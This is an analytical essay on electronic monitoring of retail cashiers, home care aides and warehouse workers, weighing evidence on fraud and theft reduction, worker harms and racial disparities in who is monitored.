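When Van Oort was learning to work the till, the colleague training her pointed out a button for correcting mistakes and told her to use it as often as she liked. Their manager spun round and asked, "You know we track that, right?", which terrified the colleague. One man told Van Oort that he had put five dollars of his own, half an hour's wages, into a drawer that came up short. Another worker said that a shortage above $75 meant automatic dismissal, and that even someone about $40 short through an honest mistake would be fired, because managers thought "they'd have the potential to do it again". If that account is accurate, the shop was punishing people for what managers predicted they might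 do. But shops were counting drawers long before exception software existed, so the fear cannot all be blamed on digital monitoring. Van Oort calls the strain of working under monitoring that is often invisible "the emotional labor of surveillance".

### When data about customers controls workers

A shop can tighten its control over staff without collecting anything new about them. Levy and Barocas use the term "refractive surveillance" for gathering data on one group and using it to manage another. In the clearest example, door counters and phone signals show when customers come in, and scheduling software uses those records to assign workers irregular hours.

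A sensor that counts a shop's customers has to exclude the staff, who walk in and out all day. Vendors therefore gave workers Bluetooth badges, registered their phones or trained cameras to recognise them. A system that could recognise employees could also track them, and vendors began to sell reports on which assistant approached which shopper and whether a sale resulted.

Customer data can also make an experienced worker easier to replace. At Chico's, a women's clothing chain, assistants used to keep paper notebooks on their regular customers, which gave them something to bargain with. The company moved those notes into an app and was developing a way to hand a departing assistant's client list to her successor. The last of the four mechanisms uses customers' data to help them serve themselves, so the shop needs fewer assistants.

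Levy and Barocas drew on vendors' material and the trade press, and they say they did not measure how many shops used these systems. Van Oort provides some evidence of use, since the stores she studied used sales and customer traffic data in scheduling. This need not harm workers, because the same forecasts could give them steadier hours if a retailer asked for that. After bad press, the scheduling company Kronos added a feature showing managers how stable and fair their schedules were.

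### The loss-prevention conference and the evidence on race

Van Oort's best evidence of a link with policing comes from NRF Protect, the National Retail Federation's annual conference on loss prevention. Loss prevention is the industry's term for stopping theft and waste. One stand invited visitors to pose for photographs in front of a police line-up, holding cards with slogans such as "I plead the 5th!" Speakers and visitors talked of catching "bad guys", by which they meant employees. A shoe retailer's representative urged the audience to take the local police chief to lunch. The exhibition hall had a "fusion center" where retailers could mingle with police from around the country. It was named after the intelligence-sharing offices that the American government set up after the September 11 attacks.

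Vendors at the conference boasted that many of the tools shown there had begun in policing or the military. This is evidence of a shared origin, but the vendors had reason to exaggerate, and their claim does not cover every tool. Agilence, for example, traces exception reporting to analysts querying till records almost three decades ago. One company at the conference ran a shared database of employees whom retailers had accused of dishonesty. When asked whether people in the shops consented to facial recognition, a man selling it replied, "Well, I hope so." He said his company only provided the technology and could not control what people did with it. The seller and the user can each blame the other, as with risk scores in court.

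There is less evidence on race. Van Oort describes the workforce as "predominantly feminized and racialized", and Levy and Barocas cite research that retail is the second most common industry for Black workers. But retail employs about one in ten Americans, so that ranking does not by itself show that Black workers are overrepresented in it. Van Oort infers from the makeup of the workforce and other scholars' research on policing that sharing data with the police can do the most harm to workers from communities that the police already watch closely.

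That is a reasonable inference about exposure. Even if shops wrongly flag every group of cashiers at the same rate, a mostly Black workforce will include more wrongly flagged Black people than a mostly white one. An accusation may also be more dangerous for someone the police already tend to suspect. But Van Oort does not report, in that paper or in the interview, whether managers flag, investigate or fire Black cashiers more often than white cashiers doing the same work.

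Her most direct example of such technology catching a Black worker involves social media rather than the till. The MIT Press Reader interview describes a promotional video by Geofeedia, a company that searched social media posts by location. The video celebrated finding a young Black man who had posted about smoking marijuana before his shift at the Mall of America, near Minneapolis, and apprehending him before he got to work. This is a disturbing thing to advertise, but one case picked for publicity cannot show whom the software usually found.

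Other vendors turned social media posts into risk scores for whole stores, and a complaint such as "I hate my job" could raise the score. Higher-scoring stores then got more security. Extra guards may record more theft simply because they are looking for it, and the same feedback loop can distort scores based on arrests.

### Sabotage and resistance

Van Oort found that the equipment regularly failed and left openings for sabotage, although she judges that the tools together still made workers less secure. *Digital Transformation of Retail Work*, a 2025 conference paper on large American chains, also describes shops with closer surveillance alongside lean staffing, high turnover and chaos. A manager who cannot fill the evening shift may not have time to read an exception report properly, and might ignore it or act on it without checking.

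*It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study of Reddit posts and interviews with workers in several sectors, found people commiserating and using technical tricks to get round monitoring. These tactics may make a shift more bearable, but they don't change the employer's rules. Organised workers sought larger changes. On Martin Luther King Jr. Day in 2015, Van Oort joined members of the Retail Action Project, a New York workers' centre, as they unfurled a banner inside the federation's annual trade show and demanded $15 an hour. She says many of the organisers campaigned on wages by day and joined Black Lives Matter protests in their free time.

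### Do the tools reduce theft?

Some retail employees do steal from their employers. ECR Retail Loss' *Staff Dishonesty in the Retail Sector* analysed 74 cases at four companies, with data on 99 dishonest acts. The evidence included interviews with offenders, tapes of security staff questioning suspects, and questionnaires that security staff filled in. Agilence describes a restaurant where cash made up only 11 per cent of sales and voids were unusually high. One employee was voiding cash sales and keeping the money. After the chain dismissed that employee, cash rose to more than 30 per cent of sales. A manager relying on instinct might have suspected the wrong person or no one at all.

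The scale of employee theft is much less certain. ASIS International's *Hello Sweetheart* (2023) puts average "shrink", the industry's word for missing stock, at 1.6 per cent of sales in 2022, the same as in 2019 and 2020. But shrink also includes shoplifting, damage and clerical errors. A security manager at Sears told Addis (1991), in *When Employees Beat the System*, that there was no way to document how much of it employees took. D'Innocenzio (2023) reported for the Associated Press that in December 2023 the retail federation withdrew its claim that organised crime caused nearly half of all shrink.

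The strongest evidence that monitoring works comes from restaurants. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 restaurants in five American chains as they adopted a product that sent managers a weekly report on suspicious transactions. The vendor's installers scheduled the installations by location and their own availability, apparently without regard to where theft was worst. The economists could therefore compare the change in restaurants that had just adopted the product with the change in those still waiting for it.

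Theft that the software could identify fell by 22 per cent, or $24 a week per restaurant. Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, about 7 per cent, which suggests that the product also stopped theft it could not detect, or that servers worked harder at selling. Without the rise in revenue, the fall in identified theft could have meant only that servers had learned which tricks set off an alert. Average tips also rose slightly. Most of the improvement came from existing staff behaving differently, and Pierce and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the version they published in 2015.

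The result is impressive, and critics of till monitoring should take it seriously, but it is harder to apply to clothing shops. Servers who stopped stealing could make up the income by earning more in tips, while a cashier on an hourly wage usually cannot. The restaurant software also reported only cases "so obvious as to be indefensible", a much stricter standard than being unlike one's colleagues. The study is therefore better evidence for narrow alerts about specific tricks than for a general risk score.

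It also undermines the conference's talk of "bad guys". Pierce and colleagues found many people stealing small amounts, and concluded that management policy mattered more than individual morals. Pay is one such policy, and Chen and Sandino (2012), in *Can Wages Buy Honesty?*, found less employee theft at convenience stores that paid more than their competitors. According to *Paying for Employee Honesty*, a summary of the study in strategy+business, savings on theft could recover almost 40 per cent of the cost of higher pay. The finding is a correlation, and better-paying shops may differ in other ways, but it suggests that retailers might reduce theft without treating anyone as a suspect.

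Replacing a manager's hunch with software has its own drawback. In *Watched but not seen*, Jansen (2025) surveyed 3,089 employees in many kinds of work in the Netherlands and found that those whom devices monitored more heavily felt less recognised at work. Monitoring by supervisors or colleagues had no such association. The survey cannot establish whether the monitoring or the feeling came first, and some respondents, such as office workers, may never have been watched by a floor manager. Still, the result casts doubt on the assumption that workers would rather be monitored by devices than by people.

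### AI loss prevention in 2025 and 2026

Newer products monitor the goods as well as the till records. Everseen, which Walmart has used, applies AI to video of checkouts and flags what looks like theft. The journalist Caleb Brennan wrote in *The American Prospect* in June 2025 that Walmart employees have found it unreliable. Much of the demand comes from self-checkout, where retailers use the software to monitor customers scanning their own goods. *Pseudo-Automation* (2024), a study of cashiers who work alongside the machines, notes that critics blame self-checkout for increasing theft.

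Pegah Moradi, a researcher at Cornell University, told Brennan that when software flags a customer, the cashier has to decide whether the customer is really stealing and deal with the customer's anger. Moradi added that managers who receive the same flags could later ask why the cashier did nothing. This would be another case of refractive surveillance, because a camera aimed at shoplifters would also produce a record of the employee. Moradi was describing a risk and did not say how often it happens.

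Walmart has also tried body cameras on shop staff. TaNeka Hightower, a Nashville employee who took part, told Brennan that constant monitoring made it very hard to organise her co-workers. Agilence now adds machine learning to the fixed rules behind its exception reports, which it says catches new schemes and reduces false positives. It designs the system so that one investigator can cover hundreds of locations. That saves money but leaves the investigator less time to find out that a cashier looked suspicious only because they were working the service desk.

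Shoplifting incidents fell by 12.4 per cent in 2025, according to a July 2026 retail federation report cited in NJBIA's *Shoplifting Declines but Fraud Schemes Continue to Rise, NRF Says*. A federation vice president attributed the fall to technology and staff training. Sensormatic Solutions, which sells security technology to shops, sponsored the report, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *NRF Study*. The figure does not show how much of the fall was due to cameras rather than training or other changes, or whether the cashiers flagged by the software had stolen.

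## Tracking time, place and pace in home care and warehouses

Home care workers, often called aides, help older and disabled people wash, dress, eat and use the toilet in their own homes. Medicaid, the US state and federal health insurance program for people with low incomes, pays for much of this work. Nobody supervises an aide in a client's home, so the state needs a record that she came. This was usually a timesheet or web form that the aide and the client both signed. US law now requires electronic visit verification (EVV), a check-in system that records who worked, where and when.

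### From the Cures Act to the aide's phone

The requirement comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Federal inspectors had been reporting fraud in personal care since 2006. *Impact of Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) on Personal Care Services Workers* (Miller, Breslin and Chapman, 2021) traces the law to an advisory that the inspectors published in 2016. The inspectors recommended background checks, a unique number for every worker, and claims that named the worker and the dates of service. They also told the federal Medicaid agency to consider further controls. Congress responded by requiring states to introduce EVV for personal care by 2020 and for home health services by 2023 or lose some federal money. Every state except Tennessee obtained an extra year for the first deadline.

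Every EVV record must include the type of service, the client, the worker, the date, the place, and the visit's start and end times. The Act does not require GPS, but the federal agency accepts it as one way of recording the place. States decide how aides check in. Many aides use a smartphone app. Some systems instead use voice recognition over the phone, which can fail when a client has a speech disorder.

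An aide using a GPS app checks in when she arrives, and the phone records the time and her position. Some states add a geofence, a virtual boundary at a set distance from the client's home, and the software flags any check-in or check-out outside it. When the aide's employer bills Medicaid, a state that ties payment to electronic visit verification compares the bill with the record of the visit. If the record is missing or doesn't match, the state can reject the bill until someone corrects the problem.

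Miriam Shestack, a Harvard law student writing for the labour site OnLabor, explains that an aide who forgets to check in, or whose phone loses its connection, gets no pay for the unrecorded time and has to sort out the problem herself. Miller and colleagues interviewed 12 clients and eight aides in Ohio, Illinois and Texas, and heard that wages had come late or short because of such errors. Aides and clients also worried about logging in and out at the exact minute, so a client who needed the toilet just as the shift began might have to wait.

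The writer Virginia Eubanks described a worse case to McCarty Carino (2021) in *An app to track home health care aides has unintended effects*. LeDanté Walker, an Arkansas man, bought his aide an extra phone so that she could use the state's app. Her first pay did not arrive, which left her $900 short for two weeks' work, and Walker spent his entire emergency fund supporting her. Arkansas and its contractor, Palco, replied that the rollout had been harder than they expected, but that they had solved the problems and aides were getting paid. Eubanks said that in late July 2021 she was still hearing from people whose aides had not been paid since March.

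Home care employers were underpaying aides long before EVV. Ming, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Wage Theft and Technology in the Home Care Context*, cite a 2008 survey in New York City in which 90 per cent of home care workers reported working off the clock. Electronic timekeeping can make underpayment easier. Some systems let employers change hours without leaving a trace, and some round times to the nearest quarter of an hour, so an aide who starts at 8.53 is paid from 9.00. But an accurate record that an aide can see, and that her employer can't change without her knowing, would help her prove what she is owed. Ming and colleagues tested rough designs for such tools with aides and experts in upstate New York. They concluded that better design could reduce errors and make employers' processes more transparent, but could also give aides more work and put their privacy at risk.

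### How tracking the aide tracks the client

Alexandra Mateescu's *Electronic Visit Verification*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, draws on interviews with advocates, activists and twenty workers and service recipients across the country. She found that officials had built the systems on a poor understanding of how aides provide care. Because an aide spends her shift with the client, tracking her movements also tracks the client's. Mateescu writes that "ambient criminalization" has discouraged disabled and older people from going about their daily lives.

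Mateescu's later *Working against the Clock* (2024) argues that EVV also draws finer distinctions between paid and unpaid care, which are particularly difficult for relatives who work as aides. Shestack retells the story of Rafaela, whom Medicaid pays to look after her mother, Ana, while she raises two young children. On some days Rafaela brings Ana home with her, and the app flags the visit because of the location, even though she is doing the work the state pays for.

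Eubanks told McCarty Carino about Kevin, a disabled man in Arkansas, and Melissa, his aide, who live together. Kevin's care plan includes meals, transport and doctor's appointments. One appointment ran late, so they stopped to eat on the way home, and Melissa clocked out there. The next morning her agency called to ask why she had clocked out at a Pizza Hut. The couple called the geofence an "invisible dog fence for humans", and other people compared electronic visit verification (EVV) to house arrest and an electronic ankle monitor. Arkansas said the geofence messages were only informational, but Melissa still had to explain to her agency where she had clocked out.

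The comparison with an ankle tag is partly an exaggeration. A tag tracks one person around the clock by order of a court or an official, and taking it off can lead to jail. The law requires EVV to record only where the service takes place and when it starts and ends, although disability groups warn that GPS could track a whole outing.

The effect on people's movements is more similar. In a 2020 survey by the National Council on Independent Living, a disability organisation, a third of respondents said they stayed home more often because they feared their aide would lose wages over a flagged visit. The council opposed EVV, and people who disliked the system may have been more likely to respond, so the true proportion could be lower. Even a much smaller proportion would be a problem, because Medicaid pays for home care partly so that disabled people can take part in ordinary life outside an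 institution.

States could fix some of this without changing federal law. According to Shestack, some states flag every location outside the home, while others let people enter planned destinations in advance. Entering destinations still gives the state a record of whom the client visits, a particular worry for people with undocumented friends or relatives. The people Miller and colleagues interviewed wanted longer grace periods, easier corrections, permission to stay logged in during outings, and no GPS at all.

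### What the fraud figures support

Fraud in home care is a real problem, and the victims are sometimes the clients. The federal health department's inspectors (HHS OIG) said in a 2016 advisory, *Medicaid Personal Care Services*, that they had opened more than 200 criminal investigations since November 2012 into fraud, harm and neglect in personal care. Some involved a single worker. A client with dementia may not be able to tell anyone that her aide never came, and some of the people Miller and colleagues interviewed thought EVV useful for that reason. They also said it kept more accurate records than paper when it worked.

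Fraud convictions involving personal care attendants have fallen since states introduced electronic visit verification (EVV). *Understanding Medicaid Home Care Amid CMS Focus on Potential Fraud and Abuse* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, counts 298 in the 2024 financial year, compared with an average of well over 400 a year from 2015 to 2022, before EVV was fully in place.

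Deterrence could explain the fall, but the number of convictions also depends on how many cases investigators pursue and how fast the courts hear them. EVV might raise the number by making fraud easier to prove. LeadingAge Ohio's *OIG Releases 2025 Snapshot on Medicaid Fraud Control Unit Performance* (2026) gives 326 personal care convictions for 2025, though the two counts may not cover the same cases. States adopted EVV at different times, so researchers might be able to compare early and late adopters, as economists compared restaurants that had till monitoring with those still waiting for it.

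The expected savings from EVV were small. Miller and colleagues report that the Congressional Budget Office projected savings of $290 million over ten years, once EVV was fully running. They estimate that EVV affects 4.8 million disabled people, so the savings come to about $6 per person a year.

Ohio's auditor, Faber (2026), reports in *Hearing on Fraud in Medicaid Personal Services Waiver Programs* that the state alone spent about $146 million designing, building, testing and supporting its system. That is half the national projection, although the two figures may not count the same public money. LeadingAge Ohio says state fraud units recover $4.64 for every dollar spent on them. This is a good argument for hiring investigators, but the figure covers all the units' cases, so it is weak evidence of whether check-in apps pay for themselves.

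Faber's office also audited how Ohio used the system in 2022. It sampled 100 providers, which can be agencies or independent aides, and found that 37 had submitted no EVV data. About 56 per cent of paid services had no matching EVV record. Faber puts the value of the unmatched claims at $1.1 billion out of nearly $2 billion, and calls this "a significant control weakness".

The $1.1 billion was not necessarily fraudulent. Ohio was then one of 34 states that paid claims whether or not they matched, so providers had little reason to use the app. The audit also cited the work of matching records and clients' worries about privacy. Faber told Congress that "technology alone does not prevent fraud", and asked for staff and analytical tools to follow up suspicious patterns. An aide who checked in at the client's door, did nothing for four hours and checked out on time would still have a perfect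 record.

### When a correction becomes a warning sign

Richland Source, a local news site, reports that Ohio has since begun phasing in EVV as a condition of payment, starting in March 2025, and that the governor's 2026 anti-fraud package would make GPS compulsory. In January 2026, the Ohio Department of Medicaid's *News for Ohio Medicaid Providers* (2026) announced that providers in the first five phases were matching 90 per cent of claims on average. That is a big improvement on 2022, but about one claim in ten still fails, and a dead battery can cause a failure as easily as a dishonest claim can.

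The usual remedy is a manual correction, and Faber's audit found that providers had manually adjusted about 34 per cent of all EVV entries. Federal officials now treat frequent corrections as suspicious. *Ohio Focused Program Integrity Review Final Report* (2026), from CMS, the federal Medicaid agency, encourages Ohio to investigate providers with unusually many manual or adjusted visits. HHS OIG's *Colorado Could Improve Its Electronic Visit Verification System* recommends that Colorado cap how often aides can use manual entries, make providers review and correct every GPS exception, and refund $8.0 million. Colorado disagreed with most of the findings.

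The inspectors have a point, since someone inventing visits would probably type them in by hand. But an honest aide would also have to type in her visits to a client who lives where the signal is poor. If the app fails at three of her ten visits a week, she needs corrections for 30 per cent of them, and a cap of 20 per cent would make her a suspect. She is in much the same position as the honest cashier on the service desk.

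A new Ohio law, the Revised Code's *Section 5164.421* (2026), goes further. Since 6 October 2026, it has required the state to draw up criteria for "high-risk" home care providers. The criteria must include repeated mismatches in check-in data, impossible travel times, unusual billing, and certain claims for care at home while the client was in hospital. A high-risk provider must verify its services by fingerprint, face, voice, a secure PIN or another approved method before Medicaid will pay.

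Some of these criteria are much better than others. Check-ins at two houses forty miles apart within ten minutes are good reason to investigate an aide, whereas repeated mismatches may only mean that she has a bad phone. As safeguards, the law lets the state accept a PIN instead of a fingerprint, forbids the sale of the data, and limits their use to checking claims and reducing fraud. But it also adds ranking by risk, the one part of carceral logic that EVV had largely lacked.

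### Ohio's fraud crackdown and Somali-owned agencies

While Ohio was tightening these rules, the argument about fraud turned to Somali immigrants. LeadingAge Ohio's *Daily Wire Investigates Medicaid HCBS Fraud in Columbus* (2026) describes a series, begun in May by the conservative outlet The Daily Wire, that focused on home care agencies owned by Somali immigrants in north Columbus. Vice President J.D. Vance responded by promising a crackdown. Ohio House's *As Ohio targets Medicaid fraud* quotes Jennifer Gross, the Republican who chairs the House's Medicaid committee, as saying the aim was to "stop the bleeding to save the services" for the frailest and poorest. The governor's spokesman pointed out that some of the providers named in the series were no longer active in Medicaid.

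Home health spending in Columbus looks odd, and an auditor would be negligent to ignore it or the history of fraud behind it. *Fraud, Politics and the Vilification of Immigrants* (MacGillis, 2026) reports that Franklin County, which includes the city and is home to some 50,000 Somali immigrants, has about 10 per cent of Ohio's population but received 38 per cent of its home health spending, more than five times as much per resident as the rest of the state. It also describes years of fraud, earlier crackdowns, and looser rules during the pandemic that made more money available.

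But the 38 per cent is a share of spending, not fraud, and is no reason to suspect a particular Somali aide. Farhiya Shirwa, who runs a clinic in Columbus, told MacGillis that the Somali community "wants the bad apples taken out", but felt that the public was treating all Somalis as "guilty unless found not guilty". This is close to what Gary Marx meant by categorical suspicion. The state could avoid it by choosing which agencies to audit based on their claims, such as bills for clients who were in hospital, and applying the same test in every county.

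Billing data can mislead auditors too. In February 2026 the federal Medicaid agency published data on spending by provider and suggested using it to spot unusual patterns. KFF warns that the main billing category for personal care combines visits of under half an hour with visits lasting a whole day. An agency whose clients need care all day will look expensive next to one that makes short visits, even if both are honest.

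### Scan rates and idle time in warehouses

A warehouse employer can usually see that a worker has turned up, so monitoring concentrates on how fast she works. Workers who pick, pack or shelve goods often scan the barcode on each item. The company uses the scans to track its stock, but they also create a timed record of the worker's activity. Software can turn this record into a rate, such as items per hour, and count long gaps between scans as idle time. The employer can then set a minimum rate and a maximum idle time, and have the software issue a warning or start dismissal when a worker fails to meet either.

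Suppose the target is 100 items an hour. A worker who spends nine minutes walking to the toilet and back has 51 minutes left to meet it, which requires a pace of nearly 118 items an hour. The scan record would show the same nine-minute gap if she had been helping a colleague lift something heavy or waiting for a jammed conveyor to restart.

Comparing workers with one another can push the pace up further. *It's Always a Losing Game* takes its title from a Reddit user's post about warehouses, delivery firms and call centres. The user says that employers compare each worker with the average and discipline those who are slower. Under that rule, the target rises when slower workers speed up. If five workers scan 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 items an hour, the average is 100 and two workers are below it. If those two speed up to 100, the average rises to 106, which puts three workers below it, including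 one who was on target before and has not slowed down.

Employers are entitled to care about output. They could avoid the spiral by setting a fixed target at a pace people can safely keep up, with time allowed for breaks and breakdowns. The Reddit author blames poor management more than the software, arguing that anyone can make a tracking app.

According to the post, workers also sacrifice safety to improve their times. That is plausible, since someone rushing to make up nine minutes may lift carelessly, but the study cannot show how often this leads to injury. It analysed 200 posts from 2019 to 2022 and ten interviews, covering many kinds of work. More than a third of the posts came from the forum r/antiwork, where people are likely to criticise their employers. Measuring the harm would require comparing injury records from similar warehouses before and after a change in the target, and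 checking that workers were not hiding injuries to protect their jobs.

The study reviews earlier research in which people changed their behaviour to suit the measure. London bus drivers worked differently to avoid being flagged by a monitoring system, and call centre workers left lines open after the customer had hung up. A warehouse worker under the same pressure might leave the heavy boxes for someone else, which would improve her rate and make her colleague's worse.

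### Suspected fraud, suspected idleness and the evidence on race

EVV is based on a suspicion of fraud. States that tie pay to a matching EVV record treat a visit without a valid record as one that may never have happened. Warehouse idle-time counts treat minutes without a scan as minutes without work, which reflects a suspicion of laziness. Both systems leave the worker to explain missing data, but an aide can lose pay for hours she worked, while a slow warehouse worker mainly risks discipline. EVV can also keep a disabled client from leaving home, whereas warehouse scanners have no client to track.

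Most of the evidence on race concerns who does the work. Ming and colleagues report that 85 per cent of American home care workers are women, 63 per cent are people of colour and 31 per cent are immigrants. Mateescu argues that EVV continues a long history of distrusting and undervaluing this workforce, and Shestack says the workforce's make-up exposes aides to "racialized suspicion". As with shop staff, the figures show who is most exposed to the system's errors, but not whether the app makes more mistakes about Black or immigrant aides than about white aides in the same programme.

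The research reviewed in the Reddit study finds that monitoring in warehouses and other low-wage work falls more heavily on women and minority workers, partly because they are more likely to hold low-paid jobs and partly because they face specific biases. This finding concerns monitored work in general, and a scan rate could still apply equally to two workers on the same shift.

The Ohio controversy is more direct evidence, because critics of the agencies singled out Somali owners. It shows how the public can come to suspect an ethnic group, but not whether EVV flags Somali aides more often than others who keep similar records. The state will soon have some of the data needed to find out. Ohio Revised Code's *Section 5162.139* (2026) requires an annual report, due by 1 March, on missing, late and manual EVV entries and claims denied because of them, with compliance trends by region and type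 of provider. If Ohio added aides' race and ethnicity to the report, researchers could check whether equally accurate workers were equally likely to lose pay.

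## Which workers are monitored most, and with what effects

Case studies of shops, home care and warehouses show how monitoring works, but not which groups of workers are monitored most. Researchers have mostly studied that question by asking workers.

### What workers report, by race

For *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work*, Hertel-Fernandez (2024) surveyed 1,273 American workers online in July 2024. About 68 per cent said their employer used some form of electronic monitoring at least some of the time. Cameras were more common (45 per cent) than tools that track how fast or how well people work (37 per cent) or where they are (27 per cent).

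Eighty-two per cent of Black workers reported some monitoring, compared with 73 per cent of Hispanic workers and 65 per cent of white workers. The gap between Black and white workers was wider for automated scheduling. A computer system at least sometimes set the schedules of 52 per cent of Black workers, 46 per cent of Hispanic workers and 30 per cent of white workers.

The margin of error is 3.3 percentage points for the whole sample and larger for each group within it. If about 150 respondents were Black, roughly matching their share of the workforce, the 82 per cent figure for Black workers would have a margin of error of about six points. That is too small to explain the 17-point gap between Black and white workers. The eight-point gap between Hispanic and white workers is less certain.

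Hertel-Fernandez attributes the racial differences to occupation and industry, because Black and Hispanic workers more often work in heavily monitored jobs. The gap may still reflect discrimination in schooling or hiring that steered people into those jobs. But his figures by race are raw percentages, so they cannot show whether managers treat Black and white colleagues differently. The make-up of the workforce in shops and home care cannot show this either.

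Low pay alone does not explain the gap either, since workers at every level of earnings and education reported similar amounts of monitoring. Employer size made much more difference. In organisations with at least 1,000 workers, 88 per cent of people reported monitoring, compared with 43 per cent in those with fewer than ten.

All these figures depend on workers knowing whether they are monitored. Monitoring software can run on a laptop without the user noticing, and a worker may assume that a broken camera is recording her. If Black workers more often have jobs with obvious monitoring, such as a camera above a till, and white workers more often have jobs with hidden monitoring, the survey would exaggerate the racial gap.

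In Britain, the best-publicised claim has weaker evidence. It comes from *Black employees are at highest risk of being targeted by worker surveillance* (2025), a press notice from the think tank IPPR, which inferred the risk from the jobs Black workers hold and did not measure monitoring by race. IPPR assumed that employers are more likely to monitor people in low-skill, low-autonomy and non-union jobs, then used a household survey to count how many Black workers had such jobs. It found that 42 per cent were in low-skill jobs, 26 per cent were in low-autonomy jobs and 73 per cent did not belong to a union.

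The notice gives no matching figures for white workers, and most British employees are not in a union either. The American survey also casts doubt on two of the assumptions, because education made little difference and union members reported more monitoring than other workers, 85 per cent against 64 per cent. Britain may be different, but IPPR would have to ask British workers about monitoring to find out.

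The Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, polled 2,209 workers in England and Wales in December 2021. The journalist Nadine White (2022) reported the results in *Black and Asian workers 'more likely to be monitored at work'*. A third of minority workers said their employer monitored everything they did at work, compared with 19 per cent of white workers. Eight per cent of Black and Asian workers said that handheld or wearable devices tracked their exact location, compared with 4 per cent of white workers. The unions were campaigning for new laws on monitoring, but their poll is still better evidence of who is monitored than an inference from job types.

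Not every survey finds a large racial gap in monitoring. In a California Labor Lab survey, 42 per cent of Hispanic and Latino workers and 33 per cent of white workers said their employers monitored how fast they worked. The lab called the differences between racial groups relatively small. Heavier monitoring also does not always mean weaker protection. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2026) reports that Black and Hispanic workers were more likely than others to say that a union contract covered these tools.

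### How suspicion can confirm itself

Employers could keep monitoring Black workers more heavily even if no manager were prejudiced and every tool were accurate. In *The Boss Is Watching*, Cavounidis, Lang and Weinstein (2023) use an economic model to explain how.

The model has two types of worker. One type fits every job. The other fits only some jobs and makes costly mistakes in the rest. Employers cannot tell the types apart when they hire, and workers can hide earlier dismissals. Let g be the share of new workers who fit every job, and β the chance that one of the others fits a particular job. The chance that a new worker fits is then

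θ0 = g + (1 − g)β

If g is 0.5 and β is 0.4, new workers fit a job 70 per cent of the time.

An employer can pay to monitor a new worker until it learns whether she fits, and dismiss her if she does not. This is worth doing only when the employer is quite unsure whether she fits. If it is almost sure that she does, it has little to learn, and if it is almost sure that she does not, it would pay to check many people and keep very few. If θ is the employer's confidence that she fits, the gain from monitoring is roughly θ(1 − θ) times the long-run cost of keeping someone who does not.

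Suppose that cost is $10,000. Monitoring is then worth $475 at 95 per cent confidence, $2,100 at 70 per cent, $2,500 at 50 per cent and $475 again at 5 per cent. If monitoring costs $2,300, an employer with 70 per cent confidence will not monitor the new worker.

Suppose employers already monitor one group, perhaps because its members once had worse schools. Of every 100 new workers in the group, 70 fit their first job and 30 lose it. All 30 belong to the type that fits only some jobs, so each has a 40 per cent chance of fitting the next one. When they look for work alongside 100 newcomers, 82 of the 130 job seekers, or about 63 per cent, fit their next job. The table follows the group through further rounds of hiring.

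| Round of hiring | Job seekers | Number who fit | Number dismissed | Chance of fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Second | 130 | 82 | 48 | 63% |
| Third | 148 | 89 | 59 | 60% |
| Eventually | 175 | 100 | 75 | 57% |

Monitoring is worth about $2,330 at 63 per cent, slightly more than it costs, and about $2,450 at 57 per cent. Employers therefore keep monitoring, and the resulting dismissals keep the pool of job seekers weak. A second group has the same abilities but is not monitored, and it stays at 70 per cent because its misfits keep their jobs.

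Employers in this model are right about the job seekers they meet, but they would be wrong to conclude that the monitored group as a whole is less able, much as Hoffman was wrong to read racial character into prison figures. Better measurement would not help, because the model has no false positives, meaning that everyone who loses a job was a poor fit for it. The harm comes from employers checking one group and not the other.

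Cavounidis and colleagues show that better schooling may not end this pattern, because employers can go on monitoring Black workers even after those workers have become more skilled, on average, than white workers. They also show that enforcing equal pay would strengthen the incentive to monitor, since keeping a worker who is poorly suited to the job costs more at a higher wage.

In the model, the racial gap in monitoring arises between jobs, so each employer can apply one rule to everyone it hires. Monitoring only the Black workers in a workplace would be illegal in the United States. The most capable Black workers prefer jobs with monitoring, where they can prove themselves and earn more. Other Black workers follow them because avoiding these jobs would reveal that they are less capable. White workers prefer jobs without monitoring. This complicates Hertel-Fernandez's explanation of his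 survey, because discrimination could still work through occupation even if occupation accounts for the whole gap in monitoring.

### What the employment records show

Direct evidence that employers monitored Black workers more than white workers is limited. The economists found one usable question, in a 1977 American household survey that asked how often a supervisor checked the respondent's work. Among those with no more than a high school education, 34 per cent of white workers said several times a day. Black workers were about six percentage points more likely to say so, after adjustment for job, pay and other differences.

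That estimate barely passed a fairly lenient statistical test. The economists also say the evidence was weak until they excluded better-educated workers, among whom they saw no difference. Choosing the sample after seeing early results makes a chance finding more likely, although the model predicts that highly skilled groups will escape monitoring.

The main test used nearly 34,000 jobs held by people in a national study that began in 1979. If employers monitor new Black workers and dismiss those who don't suit the job, Black workers should lose their jobs more often at first, but the gap should shrink as those who remain gain seniority. After adjustment for education, occupation and other differences, Black workers faced a clearly higher risk of being fired or laid off between six and eighteen months into a job. The gap fell by about 40 per cent in the following half-year, and there was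 no good evidence of any gap after about eleven years.

Another check used workers' scores on a military aptitude test, which employers seldom see. A high score should therefore protect a worker from dismissal mainly where someone is monitoring how well she works. Higher scores reduced the risk of dismissal for everyone, but the effect was about three and a half times as large for Black workers. Simple dislike of Black workers would not obviously explain this pattern, because a manager who wanted to get rid of them would have no reason to spare the able ones.

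One result contradicts the model, which predicts that the gap will be widest at the start of a job. The gap was small in the first six months and then grew. Cavounidis and colleagues suggest that white workers may have been more willing to try jobs that quickly turned out badly, but they admit that such explanations are easy to invent afterwards.

None of this tests current software, since the supervisors in 1977 were people and the job records end in 2010. In the model, monitoring also stops once a worker has proved herself, whereas a warehouse scanner keeps monitoring workers whatever their record. The model does suggest that if software cut the cost of monitoring in the example from $2,300 to $2,000, employers would start monitoring the second group too, and the figure for its job seekers would also fall to 57 per cent. The racial gap would close because the second group would become as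 badly off in the search for work as the first.

### Anxiety, unsafe speed and injury

The 2024 American survey also covered health. The table compares workers who said their employer never tracked their productivity electronically with those who said it did so all the time.

| What workers reported | Never tracked | Tracked all the time |
|---|---|---|
| Working faster than is healthy or safe | 15% | 46% |
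| Feeling anxious at work | 41% | 53% |
| An injury at work in the past year | 4% | 9% |
| An injury that needed medical attention | 2% | 7% |
| An injury that needed time off | Less than 1% | 5% |

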